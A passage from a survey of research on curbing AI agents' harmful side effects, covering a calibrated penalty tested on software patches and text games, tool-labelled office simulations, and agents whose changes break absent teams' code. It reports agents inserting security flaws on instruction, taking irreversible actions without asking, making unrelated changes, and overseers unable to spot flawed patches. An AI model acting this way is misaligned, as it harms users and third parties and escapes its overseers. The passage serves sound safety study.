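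where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, a target of 5 percent guarantees at most 8.7 percent over 300 actions and 5.4 percent over 3,000. This holds for any sequence of situations. But if the overseers give a harmful action nearly the same scores as the baseline, λ̄ is very large and the guarantee takes a long time to become useful.

### What the calibrated penalty achieved

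One test used 300 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, a language model wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. About half of the most thorough patches came from an agent instructed to include a security flaw. A smaller model scored each patch using ten calls, and the lowest-effort patch was the baseline.

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the share of problems we would expect to solve by choosing at random between the most thorough patch and the baseline patch, with the odds set to produce the same rate of flawed patches.

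| Target rate | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Random choice with the same rate of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline patch only | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Most thorough patch only | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but at these three settings it solved only one to three more problems out of 300 than the random choice would. The overseers apparently couldn't tell flawed patches from sound ones very well, and most of the control came from adjusting λ. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the rate of violations however poor the overseers are but doesn't ensure that the agent remains useful. The overseers also require 30 extra model calls for each problem.

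The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations such as theft and deception. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5 percent without a penalty to 10.9 percent with a target of 10 percent, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate was 12.7 percent and the average reward was 55.5, close to the 54 without a penalty. The baseline in this test was the option with the fewest violations, so the program already had to be able to count them.

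A limit on the violation rate doesn't protect well against irreversible damage. With a 5 percent target, 15 of the 300 accepted patches would be flawed, and the method doesn't prevent the first of them. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The method also needs feedback soon after each action on whether that action did harm, which is difficult to get if a side effect only shows up when somebody starts the next task.

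### Language-model agents that use tools

Tests of finished language-model agents measure side effects but don't reduce them. ClawsBench, for example, tests agents in simulated mail, calendar and document services. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33 percent of ClawsBench runs.

The same paper introduces EffectWorld, a simulated office for testing and training agents. Each tool is labeled by whether it only reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or does something that can't be undone. Sending an email can't be undone because the recipients may already have read it. The agent has to ask the user before using a tool of this last kind. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, failed to ask 94 times in 498 tasks and changed something unrelated in 10 percent of the tasks.

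Further training on correct examples removed these failures in the office. But in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, the original model acted without asking 7 times in 547 tasks, and the two main retrained versions did so 24 and 37 times. They had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before any irreversible action. Another version, trained on tools with varied names and with the labels written into their descriptions, acted without asking 19 times. The most careful version, which had also trained on pairs of good and bad actions, did so 5 times, but it completed 67 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for a control version.

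With the labels, the program doesn't have to calculate reachability, because a developer declares that nobody can undo a deletion. But a label applies to every use of a tool. Deleting one of two identical files gets the same label as deleting the only copy, although only the second makes some later task impossible.

Agents can also harm people who aren't involved in their conversation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied pairs of agents that worked in shared code and sometimes made changes to help each other. Some changes would break a service belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative was always available. On tasks with this risk, 43.7 percent of the helpful changes did harm. The rate ranged from almost 0 to 75 percent across models.

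They then tried one of the models with a penalty for harming the absent team and with two kinds of automatic error report. The last column is the product of the first two figures.

| Condition | Tasks with a helpful change | Share of those changes that did harm | Harmful changes per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 |
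| Report listing the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 |
| Report identifying the change responsible | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 |

The penalty and the more precise report prevented about the same amount of harm, but agents were less helpful under the penalty and more helpful when given the report. Both methods depend on tests that can detect the damage, so someone has to know in advance what the absent team needs. The future task reward was supposed to remove this requirement.

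Choudhury and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which they didn't test. An agent could change something outside its task only after a check shows that the change would leave nobody else worse off. This rule resembles the version of Alamdari and colleagues' reward that counts only other people's losses, but it would block the change instead of lowering the agent's reward.

None of these studies has a language-model agent predict how its actions will affect later tasks and use the prediction to avoid damage. The closest are the household planners in which a language model predicts the next few requests, but they use the predictions to save time. The calibrated penalty could use such predictions without any change to its formula. An overseer could list twenty things the user might plausibly ask for and score each action by how many would still be possible afterward. Deleting the only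 copy of a file would then score worse than deleting a duplicate, even though both actions use the same tool.
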